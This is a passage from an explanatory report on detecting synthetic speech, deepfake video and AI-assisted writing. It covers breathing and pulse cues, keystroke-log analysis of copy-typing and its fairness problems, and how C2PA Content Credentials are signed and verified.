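In October 2026 Staněk and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, tested a wider range of bodily cues on far more varied recordings. They calculated 36 markers for each recording, of which 14 describe breathing, 16 the voice (including pitch, jitter and shimmer), and six timing, such as speaking rate, pauses and filler words. They pooled English recordings from public research collections, 12,198 real and 70,085 synthetic, and kept only those longer than 14 seconds, since breathing and pauses take time to measure.

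Two standard classifiers then turned the 36 numbers into a score. Logistic regression gives each marker a fixed weight and adds them up, while the support vector machine used here can draw a curved boundary between the real and synthetic groups. The team also kept one source out of training, the matched collections MLAAD (synthetic) and M-AILABS (real), to test the method on unfamiliar material. The table gives equal error rates, so lower is better.

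| Training material | Test material | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | Same sources | 27.60% | 21.40% |
| All except MLAAD/M-AILABS | Same sources as in training | 29.47% | 41.25% |
| All except MLAAD/M-AILABS | MLAAD/M-AILABS | 32.77% | 37.83% |

At the best figure, 21.40 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag about one genuine recording in five and miss about one synthetic recording in five. The 21.40 and 32.77 per cent figures come from different classifiers, so the difference between them does not show how much an unfamiliar dataset worsens detection. Logistic regression did only about three percentage points worse on the unfamiliar pair. The support vector machine did badly on both sets once the pair was missing from its training, so its best score may depend heavily on the particular mixture of recordings.

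These results are so much worse than a perfect score partly because of the recordings' length. A person who breathes 8 to 14 times a minute takes two or three breaths in 14 seconds, too few to estimate a rate, whereas the synthetic news readings of 2024 lasted almost six minutes on average. The generators also differ. The Florida team tested a couple of news voices with hardly any breaths, so their detector only had to pick up the absence. The Brno markers have to separate people from many different generators, some of which may produce breaths, so detection depends on whether the breathing is plausible.

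Staněk and colleagues note that two of their sources contain only synthetic speech, so a classifier could learn how those sources sound in general instead of how synthesis sounds. The same speakers, sentences or generators may also appear in both training and test data, because some collections lack the labels needed to separate them. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from the results whether the differences come from physiology or from the datasets.

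The individual weights in the logistic regression are hard to interpret. Two of the three largest belong to different measures of shimmer but have opposite signs, which commonly happens when a model contains several measurements of nearly the same thing. Longer breaths pushed a recording's score towards "synthetic" and more frequent breaths pushed it towards "real", but these weights may not show how breathing in synthetic speech differs from real breathing.

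### Breath as a hint to a neural network

*BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses breath only to guide a neural network. A separate program marks the moments when the speaker breathes, and a small module amplifies the network's internal signals at those moments. The researchers trained the network on speech from 2019 and tested it on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians. The network's equal error rate was 4.70 per cent, compared with 5.52 per cent for the best earlier detector they list. Without the breath module, it was 6.16 per cent.

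A further test makes this harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues fed false breath marks to the module in the trained detector. The error rate was 4.71 per cent when they marked every moment as free of breath and 4.68 per cent when they marked every moment as a breath. They conclude that the trained detector does not depend on these marks, and argue that the network learned to pick up breath cues by itself during training.

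That may be right, but their clips lasted about four seconds, in which a speaker takes less than one breath on average. The error rate on the same recordings also rose to between 5.01 and 11.10 per cent when they changed the layer sizes in the final classifier, which is unrelated to breath. The improvement of 1.46 points could therefore come from the extra module's general effect on training. Training the module on randomly placed marks would help to show whether breath contributed to the improvement.

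### Voices that breathe on request

Missing breaths are also becoming a less reliable sign of synthesis. Developers can now train on speech with labelled breaths, such as *NonverbalTTS* (2025), a public English collection in which breath and laughter are the most frequent nonverbal sounds. A 2026 research challenge asked entrants to produce 16 kinds of nonverbal sound wherever a script called for them. Users of commercial and open-source products can already type a tag into the text, such as one for an inhalation, and the software should make the sound at that point.

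In *NVV-SuperBench*, Xue, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 speech systems do this. The table shows three that offer breath sounds. The middle column is the share of requested sounds that another AI model judged to be present and in roughly the right place. The last column is the average accuracy score from human listeners, out of 5. Both columns are for English and include every sound the system offers, such as laughter and coughs, so they are only a rough guide to its breath sounds.

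| System | Breath tags | Requested sounds produced | Listeners' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | Breath, quick breath | 45.1% | 2.22 |
| Dia | Inhale, exhale | 70.5% | 2.99 |
| ElevenLabs | Exhale | 78.7% | 4.21 |

Xue and colleagues found that quiet mouth sounds and long emotional effects such as sobbing remain difficult. A system that adds breaths on request may not add them as often as a person would breathe, so a detector that examines timing might still detect its output. But the crude rule from 2024 can fail if someone adds a few tags to the text.

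A forger can also use a real person's breaths through voice conversion, which makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. Layton and colleagues cite 2022 work by Zohreh Mostaani and Mathew Magimai Doss, who found that text-to-speech failed to produce proper breathing while voice conversion seemed to keep the original speaker's breathing patterns. Layton and colleagues gave this little weight because text-to-speech was becoming far more common. Still, natural breathing in a phone message may come from an impostor.

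### Reading a pulse from skin colour

Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the skin darkens very slightly and then recovers. The change is too faint to see, but a computer can average the colour of the whole face in each frame and look for a regular rise and fall. *Exposing Deepfake with Pixel-wise AR and PPG Correlation from Faint Signals* (2021) credits W. Verkruysse with first showing, in 2008, that an ordinary camera can measure heart rate this way, a technique called remote photoplethysmography.

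A pulse of 72 beats a minute is 1.2 beats a second, so in video at 25 frames a second one beat lasts about 21 frames. Programs usually look for rhythms between 0.7 and 4 cycles a second, or 42 to 240 beats a minute. Movement and changes in lighting affect skin colour much more than the pulse does, so a common method called CHROM combines the colour channels to cancel them. It first divides the red, green and blue values by their averages over time, then calculates:

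X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

S = X − αY

Here α is how much X varies divided by how much Y varies. Suppose a lamp brightens and raises all three channels by 0.01. X rises by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, and Y rises by 0.015 + 0.01 − 0.015 = 0.01. If nothing else changes, α is 1, so X and Y cancel and S does not change. A heartbeat affects green more than red, so it does not cancel this way and remains visible in S.

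*FakeCatcher* (2019) proposed using pulse signals to detect synthetic portrait videos. The reasoning, given in *DeepRhythm* (2020), was that manipulating a face would disturb or destroy the heartbeat's rhythm in the video. Early results looked strong, and *Exposing Deepfake with Pixel-wise AR and PPG Correlation from Faint Signals* reports 94.65 per cent accuracy for the first detector of this kind. However, most of these tests used face swaps, which turned out to be the type of fake most likely to contain a pulse signal.

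### Heartbeats from the driving footage

Face-swapping software takes a real video, called the driving footage, and replaces the face in each frame with someone else's, keeping the original movements, expressions and background. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), a German research institute, announced that the resulting video can also keep the heartbeat of the person in the driving footage.

The institute's researchers filmed twelve people, recorded the heartbeats of some of them with an electrocardiogram, which measures the heart's electrical activity, and made several hundred face swaps from the videos. In genuine videos, the heart rate they read from the face differed from the reference measurement by 1.8 beats a minute on average. In the fakes, it differed from the heart rate of the person in the driving video by 1.9 beats with one swapping tool and 3.2 with another. The institute described the patterns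 as an exact match, which is too strong, because the median correlation between the two heart rates over the course of a video was 0.89 for one tool and 0.55 for the other.

This probably happens because a new face has to match the lighting and skin tone of every frame, and the pulse's faint flush is part of that skin tone. The software copies the pulse even though nobody designed it to.

How much of a person's pulse remains in a fake video depends on how the fake was made. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, used videos of 81 people who wore a pulse sensor during filming. They made 594 face swaps and 594 motion-transfer videos, in which software makes a filmed person move like someone in a different video. They then compared the pulse readable in each video with the sensor's record of the original person.

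| Type of video | Average error in heart rate | Correlation with the sensor's pulse wave |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.13 beats a minute | 0.753 |
| Face swap | 5.70 | 0.672 |
| Motion transfer | 12.51 | 0.474 |

The swaps kept a weakened but recognisable pulse, and motion transfer destroyed most of it.

A trace of the body can therefore end up in a fake because the forger started from real material, or because a generator learned to produce it from examples. Forgers can carry over a trace from real material without effort or knowledge, which is why face swaps had heartbeats before anyone intended them to. Training a generator to produce a trace takes data, and developers need a reason to do it. Speech developers had one, since listeners judge how natural a voice sounds partly by its breathing. Viewers can't see a pulse, so video developers have had less incentive. Harraq and Aldwairi wrote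 in *PulseGuard* (July 2026) that they knew of no talking-face generator that explicitly models a heartbeat.

### What pulse detectors respond to

Talking-face software animates a single photograph to match a soundtrack, so there is no driving footage whose pulse could carry over into the fake. These videos should therefore be among the easiest fakes for a pulse detector to catch. Harraq and Aldwairi tested an older pulse detector on talking-face videos and measured its AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector's developers had reported an AUC of 0.999 on face swaps, but on talking faces it was only 0.576. Harraq and Aldwairi's own detector had an AUC of 0.826, though they did not claim that it was picking up a heartbeat.

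In November, Harraq and Aldwairi's *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026) gave good reason for that caution. A simple CHROM colour signal separated real videos from talking-face fakes almost perfectly, while a neural network trained to measure the pulse did worse, with an AUC of 0.869. If the heartbeat distinguished the fakes, the network should have done better, because it measures the pulse more accurately. Harraq and Aldwairi then varied the input to find out what the CHROM detector was using.

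| Input to the detector | AUC on talking-face videos |
|---|---|
| Colour of the face | 0.998 |
| Colour of the background | 0.998 |
| Face, heart-rate frequencies only (0.7 to 4 cycles a second) | 0.943 |
| Face, faster changes only (4 to 12 cycles a second) | 0.992 |
| Face, with the frames in random order | 0.521 |

A background has no pulse, so the detector must have been using something else. Adding an artificial heartbeat to the fakes raised the share that passed as real only from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. But when the researchers removed all colour changes faster than 8 cycles a second, 97 per cent passed, which showed that the detector was responding to a rapid flicker from frame to frame.

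To find out where the flicker comes from, Harraq and Aldwairi regenerated 199 real videos with face-animation software. Animating the face from the first frame alone produced a detectable flicker, with an AUC of up to 0.931. Rebuilding each frame from itself produced almost none (AUC 0.582). They tentatively suggest that the software renders every frame separately from the same still image, so nothing keeps its small colour errors consistent over time. If so, the flicker is a flaw in the generator, like the smeared faces and odd limbs in AI images, and a better generator might not produce it.

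The detector also labelled 99.1 per cent of real videos fake when Harraq and Aldwairi tested it on a collection it had not seen in training. Real videos gathered in the same way as its training material mostly passed, so it had largely learned which collection a video came from. This evidence is limited because the test set had about 100 real videos of only nine people, and their classifiers resemble the published pulse detectors but are not identical to them. The experiments show that these detectors do not mainly rely on a pulse, not that every talking-face video lacks one.

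### Patterns that are harder to copy

Blood flow in the face may still be a useful cue. The Fraunhofer researchers accept that a heart rate measured over the whole face no longer exposes a good fake, but blood flow also varies across the face, and a face swap may not reproduce that pattern correctly. In a preliminary experiment, a detector they trained on maps of local blood flow reached an AUC of 0.874. They expect forgers to try to imitate these patterns.

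Yang and colleagues give more direct evidence that a damaged pulse can be informative. A detector using only pulse-related features reached an AUC of 0.893 on their face swaps, with an equal error rate of about 18 per cent. Facial movement alone performed at about chance (0.512), since the movements in a face swap come from a real person. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.928, which suggests that the relationship between pulse and movement is also informative. After further training, the combined detector scored 0.861 on a public set of face swaps.

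This detector may still be recognising the tools that made the fakes. Yang and colleagues used only two programs for the swaps and one for motion transfer. Harraq and Aldwairi recommend checks that would help rule this out, such as running the detector on the background, shuffling the frames, and testing it on real videos from other sources. A detector that depends on blood flow should fail on the background and accept real faces from unfamiliar sources.

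Layton and colleagues suggest checking whether each breath falls at a sensible point in the sentence. This would catch a breath that interrupts a phrase, but it would not help with voice conversion, where a real speaker chose when to breathe.

Even a perfect measurement of a pulse or breath would not show whose it was. Yang and colleagues could compare each video with a sensor reading from the person filmed, but someone who finds a video online has no such reading. The recording device would have to take one while recording, as some microphones do by sensing the speaker's body.

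## Keystroke timing as evidence of human writing

Text carries no sensor noise. The word "hello" is the same five characters whether a person typed it, pasted it or got it from a chatbot, so any physical evidence of a human writer has to come from the writing process, which in practice means a log of what the writer did at the keyboard. Unlike sensor noise, such a log exists only if software was already recording when the writing began.

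### What the software records

*Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical logger that runs inside a web page. It records, in milliseconds, when the writer presses and releases each key or mouse button. It also records the cursor's position, the running word count and the exact change to the text.

Suppose a writer presses T at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 90, and presses H at 160. The T is down for 90 milliseconds, the gap before the next key is 70, and the time from one press to the next is 160. Most studies focus on the press-to-press time, called the inter-key interval.

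From thousands of such intervals, researchers calculate averages, spreads and counts of pauses. Crossley and colleagues used pause thresholds of 0.2 seconds and two seconds. Intervals above the first are mostly too long to be finger movement alone, and those above the second generally go with planning or revising. A run of typing between two long pauses is called a burst. The log also shows what share of the typed characters remains in the final text. That share is 0.82 for a writer who types 1,000 characters and ends up with 820, and 1 for someone who copies a text without mistakes.

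The argument that keystroke timing reflects thought comes from writing research. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes described writing as a repeating cycle of planning, putting ideas into words, and revising. On this account, writers pause before a sentence because they are working out what to say, and delete a whole phrase because they have changed their minds. Someone copying a finished text doesn't need to plan or revise it.

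### Composing and copying

For *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018) logged the keystrokes of 463 eighth-grade students at a school in the western United States. The students retyped an article, drafted an essay, and edited their drafts in a later session. The table gives medians.

| Measure | Copying | Drafting | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
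| Share of time in pauses over two seconds | 45.1% | 72.7% | 98.1% |
| Share of time before the first keystroke | 0.02% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Share of time in pauses before jumping elsewhere to make a change | 5.8% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Length of those jumps, in characters | 6 | 26 | 162.5 |

The differences fit the theory, but students who were copying, and so had nothing to plan, still spent almost half their time in long pauses because they had to find their place in the article, remember a few words and look back at the keyboard. They also typed more slowly within words than when drafting. A long pause on its own is therefore weak evidence of thought. Where the pause falls and whether the writer then goes back to change something are more informative.

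Crossley and colleagues built a detector from keystroke measures. They selected 500 good essays that American adults had composed online and paid other people to copy them word for word. On average, the composers inserted 308 characters into text they had already written and deleted 115 words, while the copyists inserted 11 characters and deleted 17 words. A classifier trained on 65 measures correctly identified 297 of 300 logs that were not used in training. Two of the three mistakes were composed essays whose writers had inserted almost nothing. The researchers could not tell whether these writers had planned carefully and typed cleanly or had copied the essays from somewhere.

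An accuracy of 99 per cent is probably far too optimistic for a classroom. The copyists were following instructions and had no reason to disguise their copying. They were also different people from the composers, so the classifier may have picked up differences between the two groups. Crossley and colleagues cite an earlier study that separated copied passages from freely written e-mails with only 78 per cent accuracy, though it used much shorter texts.

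Trezise, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics*, had 62 university students write freely, copy a text, and copy their own work. When writing freely, the students typed in shorter bursts, paused longer and revised more than in either copying task. The studies therefore broadly agree that composing and copying produce different keystroke logs. But the students who copied their own work had written it themselves, so an honest student who drafts an essay by hand and then types it up could easily be mistaken for a cheat.

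### Irregular timing

Some proposed detectors use much less of the log, measuring only how irregular the typing is. They divide the standard deviation of the intervals between keystrokes by the average interval. Intervals of 100, 100, 100 and 500 milliseconds give about 0.87. A program that enters text at intervals of 50, 60, 50 and 60 milliseconds gives about 0.09.

David Condrey tested this idea in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (January 2026). Condrey runs Writerslogic, which sells authorship verification, and so has a commercial interest in which methods people trust. The study compared 13,000 typing sessions by 1,060 people with 5,000 simulated sessions in which software entered the text. Average irregularity was 0.99 for the people and 0.15 for the software. Five classifiers, each using seven timing measures, separated the two groups perfectly.

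Condrey then gave the classifiers 2,000 sessions in which software imitated the general statistics of human typing. Each classifier accepted at least 99.8 per cent of them as human. A detector that required more irregularity, with a threshold of 0.90, would have rejected 32.6 per cent of the real people and still accepted 44 per cent of the best imitations.

The 99.8 per cent figure applies to imitation by software. For copy-typing, Condrey used existing recordings, including 34 in which students typed out essays that ChatGPT had written. All 34 passed the irregularity threshold of 0.269, and so did all 879 sessions in a larger pool that included them.

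That result is less surprising than it looks, because Condrey had set the threshold to catch software, and copyists are people. The five classifiers had also been trained only to distinguish people from simple automation, whereas Crossley and colleagues trained theirs on copied essays. The January study therefore shows that a tool designed to catch bots will let a copyist through, but not that copying and composing look the same.

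Condrey also offers a proof that timing alone contains no information about who composed a text. The proof assumes that a person types a given text with the same timing whether composing or copying it. Deane's students did not, and Condrey accepts that the assumption is an idealisation. Condrey's comparison of the 34 copied sessions with 37 composed ones is more convincing. Their irregularity hardly differed, and a simple classifier using that measure got 39.4 per cent wrong. The comparison used a small sample and a single measure, but it is a good reason not to rely on irregularity.

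Condrey wrongly writes that earlier keystroke detectors did not consider copy-typing. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected logs of 34 people typing out ChatGPT's answers and 90 people paraphrasing an AI's text, along with unaided writing by the same people. The 34 copied sessions in Condrey's test come from this group's data. Depending on the setting, the group's detectors had F1 scores between 64 and 96 per cent on writers and texts that were not in their training data. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were really assisted with the share of assisted texts that the detector flagged.

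The low end of that range is worse than it sounds, because flagging every text when half are assisted gives an F1 score of 67 per cent on the usual version of the measure. The detectors also did worse against artificially generated timing. Ferlazzo (2026) reported in *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty* that the group was still developing the method in August 2026.

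### Slowing down before difficult words

*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, March 2026) proposes a measure that depends on the content of the text. It is based on the idea that people composing text hesitate before difficult passages because they are still working them out, while people copying text type at a speed limited mainly by how fast they can move their fingers. The test scores the difficulty of each word, for instance by how unexpected it is given the preceding words, and compares that score with the writer's delay before typing it.

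The comparison uses a rank correlation, which depends only on order. Suppose a writer types five words, and from the easiest word to the hardest the delays are 300, 250, 200, 900 and 400 milliseconds. Ranked from shortest to longest, the delays are 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4, while the difficulty ranks are 1 to 5. The differences between the ranks are 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 10. The correlation is then:

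1 − (6 × 10) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.5

A slow typist can score as highly as a fast one, because only the order of the delays matters. Condrey reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

In a separate experiment, Condrey trained a classifier on essays by 4,971 writers and always tested it on a writer it had not seen. Its AUC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. A school that used such a classifier to judge individual students would still make many mistakes.

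The 0.83 comes from testing a seven-feature classifier against copy-and-paste and three kinds of imitated timing. Only one feature was a proxy for the correlation, and the two most useful were both general descriptions of timing. The test included no people copy-typing, so it doesn't show how well the correlation exposes copyists. The essays and scholarly writing also came from different collections than the typing exercises, so some of the gap between their correlations may come from the tasks and the people. Condrey acknowledges that the method still needs a study in which the same people both compose and copy.

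Someone could also fake the hesitations. Condrey estimates that a cheat would need 30 to 60 minutes to prepare a convincing performance of a 1,500-word text, about as long as writing it, though nobody in the study tried this.

### Copy-typing in a real exam

The most realistic evidence on copy-typing comes from people who were trying to hide it. The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that people take at home, and its security measures stop them pasting text into an answer. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), who all work at Duolingo, trained a neural network on 12,000 answers from sessions in which human proctors had confirmed cheating and 126,000 answers from sessions with no violations. The network received the timing, type and text position of each action, but not the letters people typed.

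The network's AUC was 0.952, which supports the view that copying leaves a detectable pattern even when the copyist has a motive to hide it. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, it caught only 41.4 per cent of copied ones. If 200 of 10,000 answers were copied, the network would catch about 83 of them at that threshold and also flag 98 honest answers, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong. It may also perform worse on copyists in general, because its training examples included only those whom proctors had caught, partly through an AI-text detector.

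The network wrongly flagged honest test takers more often in some regions than in others. The table shows the rates for four of the seven largest regions.

| Region | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 2.79% |
| Southern Asia | 1.49% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.32% |
| Northern America | 0.23% |

The network was about twelve times as likely to flag an honest test taker from Eastern Asia as one from Northern America, a large difference for the people wrongly flagged. Niu and colleagues call the differences between regions small because the network cleared at least 97 per cent of honest answers in every region. The cause of the differences is unclear, since keyboards, typing habits and experience of writing in English may all vary by region.

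Before Duolingo acts on an alert, a proctor watches the recording of the session and looks for supporting evidence. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested this process by attaching fake copy-typing alerts to sessions that had already passed review and sending them to proctors who did not know about the experiment. They did this twice, with 170 sessions each time. Between the two rounds, Duolingo told proctors to accept an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour on the video. It also removed "irregular typing patterns" from the list of supporting evidence, so proctors could no longer use them to support a typing alert.

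| Nationality of test taker | Fake alerts rejected, original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |
| All test takers | 50% | 71% |

Each nationality group contained only 15 to 30 people, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, proctors accepted half of the fake alerts in the first round and 29 per cent in the second. Human review prevented some wrongful accusations but far from all, and in the first round it protected Chinese test takers least.

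### Writers whom a log can misjudge

All these methods assume that writers compose at a keyboard and type fairly fluently. Someone who dictates a first draft leaves no keystrokes for it, so the log may look as though the text came from elsewhere. In the March study, Condrey lists other groups for whom the method may fail. People with motor impairments may pause at irregular points for physical reasons. Blind writers who use screen readers wait for audio feedback, and the timing of eye-gaze and switch controls reflects the device as much as the writer. Children and people who type with two fingers can also pause in ways that resemble planning.

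Keystroke analysis may misjudge second-language writers in either direction. Searching for a word can slow them down even when they are copying, which could make copied text look composed, according to Condrey. But a classifier trained on fluent writers might treat their hesitations as signs of copying. Condrey cites a 2024 study of large writing assessments that found negligible differences between demographic groups in keystroke-based detection. The Duolingo figures are less reassuring, so the differences probably depend on the test, the software and who is typing.

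Condrey recommends measuring each writer's own baseline, which would avoid comparing a disabled student with an average typist. But a student's writing process changes from one assignment to the next. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, analysed 8,576 writing sessions by students at two American middle schools over a full school year. For each of 41 measures, they calculated how much of the variation came from lasting differences between students. A score of 1 would mean that each student always wrote in the same way, and 0 that all the variation was from session to session.

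Many of the measures scored zero for stability. The main exceptions were measures of basic typing speed, such as the time between letters within a word, which reached 0.68 in one group. Measures of revision, which matter more for recognising composition, were among the least stable. Some of this variation was to be expected, because the assignments ranged from stories to lab reports and class notes. But ordinary schoolwork is varied too, so a teacher learns little from noticing that a student revised far less than last time.

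### Replays in schools

Schools can also use a log without a classifier. A writing replay plays the log back so a teacher can watch sentences appear, change and disappear. Babalola and colleagues collected their data with Writing Observer, a research tool that works inside Google Docs. It records each insertion and deletion, the pauses between them, and the student's movements through the document, which the researchers used to estimate reading time.

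The logging software behind *NIRVANA* (2026), a collection of student essays, records keystrokes, cursor movements and copy-and-paste. It also has a version of ChatGPT built into the writing page, so it stores the student's questions and the chatbot's answers. A teacher watching the replay could see a student ask for a paragraph and then paste or reword it. This makes openly permitted AI use much easier to follow, but the teacher would not see a student using a second chatbot on a phone.

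An ordinary edit history can help a student who is falsely accused of using AI. *More Human Than Human*, a personal newsletter by willfaitel and so a weak source, recounts the case of William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis. In 2023 the detector GPTZero flagged his history exam as AI-written, and he received a failing grade and a referral to the university's honour court. He cleared his name by presenting his Google Docs edit history and showing that GPTZero also flagged the Book of Genesis. The edit history only had to be better evidence than the detector's score, not proof of authorship beyond doubt.

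Using a replay to accuse someone is riskier. Little research measures how often teachers misread replays, and the closest evidence is Duolingo's experiment with trained proctors, who also had video. A large paste may be the student's own paragraph from another document, and steady typing with few corrections may mean the student was copying out a handwritten draft. Students who dictate, or who write on paper because of a disability, may have no gradual history, so the lack of one should not count against a student.

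### Someone typed it

Keystrokes are better evidence of who was typing than of whether the person was composing. Niu and colleagues also built a tool that uses typing and mouse movements to tell whether the same person took two tests, in order to catch paid helpers. At the same 1 per cent false alarm rate, it recognised 89 per cent of the matching pairs, while the other network caught 41 per cent of copied answers. A person's typing rhythm is a fairly steady habit, which also makes it biometric data, whereas composing is a mental activity that the log records only indirectly.

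Even a perfect detector of copy-typing could not show where the ideas came from. A student can ask a chatbot for an argument, understand it, and write it up with real pauses, false starts and second thoughts. Condrey's January study also included 1,446 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier AI model. Typing was no more regular when writers accepted most of the suggestions than when they accepted fewer.

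Cryptographically sealing a keystroke log can protect it from later tampering, but it cannot show that the typist thought of the words. Checking that requires a test of something other than typing. Condrey suggests interrupting writers to ask them to summarize their argument or explain why they chose an example, though the interruptions could make the writing worse. A teacher can ask the same questions after the essay is finished, even if the student dictated it.

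## How Content Credentials are made and checked

A Content Credential, technically called a manifest, is a signed package of statements about a file. It seals a photograph, video, sound recording or document much as software can seal a keystroke log.

A manifest has three parts. Its assertions are individual statements, for example that someone cropped the file. Its claim lists those assertions, and its signature covers the claim. The following example follows version 2.3 of the technical specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January. By July the current version was 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

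Suppose a news agency's photographer uses a camera that signs its files to take a picture of a flooded street. An editor at the agency crops the picture, and a newspaper puts a smaller copy on its website.

### Inside the camera

The camera ties the manifest to the exact picture by calculating a hash of the JPEG file and writing it into the manifest. Because the manifest is stored inside the same file, adding the hash would change the file's hash. The camera therefore leaves the manifest out of the calculation, and the part it leaves out is called an exclusion range.

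Suppose a camera inserts a 60,000-byte manifest after the first 20 bytes of a picture. It hashes bytes 0 to 19 and everything from byte 60,020 onwards, and records which bytes it skipped. The manifest's final length depends on the signature, which doesn't exist yet, so the camera first inserts a draft with padding for the signature (C2PA recommends 25 kilobytes). After signing, the camera trims the padding so that the manifest's total length stays the same and the hash remains correct.

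The hash and the record of skipped bytes make up the hard binding. (For JPEG files, C2PA now prefers a version that hashes the file's named segments separately, but the principle is the same.) The camera then writes its other assertions and hashes each one. The four-character hashes below are made up.

| Assertion | Contents | Hash of the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Hard binding | The picture's hash is 7A3F; skip bytes 20 to 60,019 | 18C4 |
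| Actions | The camera created this file | 5E90 |
| Metadata | Camera model, time, GPS position | 92B1 |
| Thumbnail | A small copy of the picture | D40A |

The claim lists the four assertions with their hashes and the name of the device or software that made the manifest. The camera signs only the claim, but this indirectly protects everything else. If a forger changes the GPS position, the metadata assertion's hash changes from 92B1 to, say, 6F2D, and no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger also updates the hash in the claim, the signature no longer matches, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

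The claim separates "created" assertions, which the signer takes responsibility for, from "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as a caption the photographer typed. Ordinary photo metadata outside the manifest has an even weaker status. If the camera writes the GPS position only in that metadata, the hard binding can protect it from later changes, but the signer does not vouch for its accuracy. The signer vouches for the position by putting it in a created assertion.

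### The certificate and the timestamp

The camera's signature comes with a certificate for its public key. A certificate authority on C2PA's trust list issues this certificate after the product passes C2PA's conformance programme, as the authority SSL.com explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. The listed authority may instead sign the certificate of an intermediate authority, which then signs the camera's. The camera includes its own certificate and any intermediate ones in its signature, so a checking tool needs only the listed authority's certificate to follow the chain.

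Certificates expire, which would be a problem for a news archive. Suppose the camera's certificate is valid from March 2026 to March 2027, the camera signs the flood picture on 10 June 2026, and a reader checks it in 2028. Without further evidence of when the picture was signed, the tool has to check the certificate against the 2028 date, and the check fails.

A trusted timestamp solves this problem. The signing software sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the date and time and signs the result without needing to see the picture. A tool that finds a valid timestamp uses the timestamp's date instead of the current date, so the 2028 reader's check passes. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for timestamp authorities.

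The timestamp also limits the damage if somebody steals the camera's key. If the certificate authority revokes the certificate with effect from September, the flood picture still passes because its timestamp shows that the signature existed in June. A forger who signs a new picture with the stolen key in October cannot get a June timestamp from an honest timestamp authority.

The timestamp proves only that the signature existed by a certain moment, not when the photographer took the picture, since the camera may have been offline for a week. An offline camera can record its own "claimed time of signing", but checking tools do not use that time to decide whether the certificate was in force. Other software can add a trusted timestamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired (C2PA, 2025).

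### From the camera to the web page

When the editor opens the picture, the editing program first verifies the camera's manifest. It records the result in a new assertion that makes the original picture an "ingredient" of the new one. The assertion also contains a hash of the camera's manifest and identifies the original as the parent. An ingredient can instead be a component, such as a logo placed on a picture, or an input, such as a prompt for an AI generator.

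The program then records that it opened and cropped the picture, calculates a hash of the cropped file, assembles a new claim, and signs it with its own key. It copies the camera's manifest into the new file. The newspaper's publishing software repeats the process when it makes a smaller copy for the website, so that copy contains three manifests.

| Step | Who signs | What the hard binding covers | Main actions | Parent |
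|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Camera | Original file | Created | None |
| Crop | Editing program | Cropped file | Opened, cropped | Camera's file |
| Web page | Publishing software | Small web copy | Opened, resized | Cropped file |

The last manifest in the file is the active one. Only its hard binding can match the picture on the web page, because the other two manifests describe earlier files that are no longer there. A checking tool can still verify the camera's signature and assertions, but it cannot compare the camera's hash with the original picture. The reader has to trust that the editing program made that comparison before the crop and recorded the result honestly. If nobody has removed the camera's signed thumbnail, the reader can compare it with the published picture by eye as a rough check.

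Suppose the editor had brightened the picture before cropping it, using a program that ignores Content Credentials but leaves the camera's manifest in place. The hash in that manifest would no longer match the picture, and the cropping program would record the failure. The cropping program's own manifest could still pass every check. C2PA accepts such gaps because it reasons that a reader can still rely on whoever signed the latest manifest.

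If the newspaper wants to add a late timestamp or correct some metadata without changing the picture, its software can write an update manifest, which has no hard binding of its own and relies on the previous one. An update manifest cannot include actions such as cropping or resizing. Software can also remove some earlier assertions, such as a location, but it must record the removal and cannot remove a hard binding or the list of actions.

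### Hard and soft bindings

Even a harmless change, such as a social network saving the newspaper's picture at lower quality, breaks the hard binding. The network may also discard the manifest.

Soft bindings let a tool find the manifest again. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and links it to the picture with a watermark or a content fingerprint. With a watermark, the publishing software hides an identifier in the pixels, and a checking tool later reads it and retrieves the matching manifest from the repository. A content fingerprint is a short code calculated from how the picture looks, without changing the picture. The tool calculates this code and searches the repository for the closest match. Because the search is approximate, C2PA recommends that the user inspect the result.

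Finding the manifest does not prove that the copy is unaltered. The recovered manifest's hard binding describes the original bytes, so it will not match a recompressed copy. C2PA forbids tools from using a soft binding in its place. The user can compare the copy with the thumbnail, but has to judge whether any difference matters.

### Checking the picture

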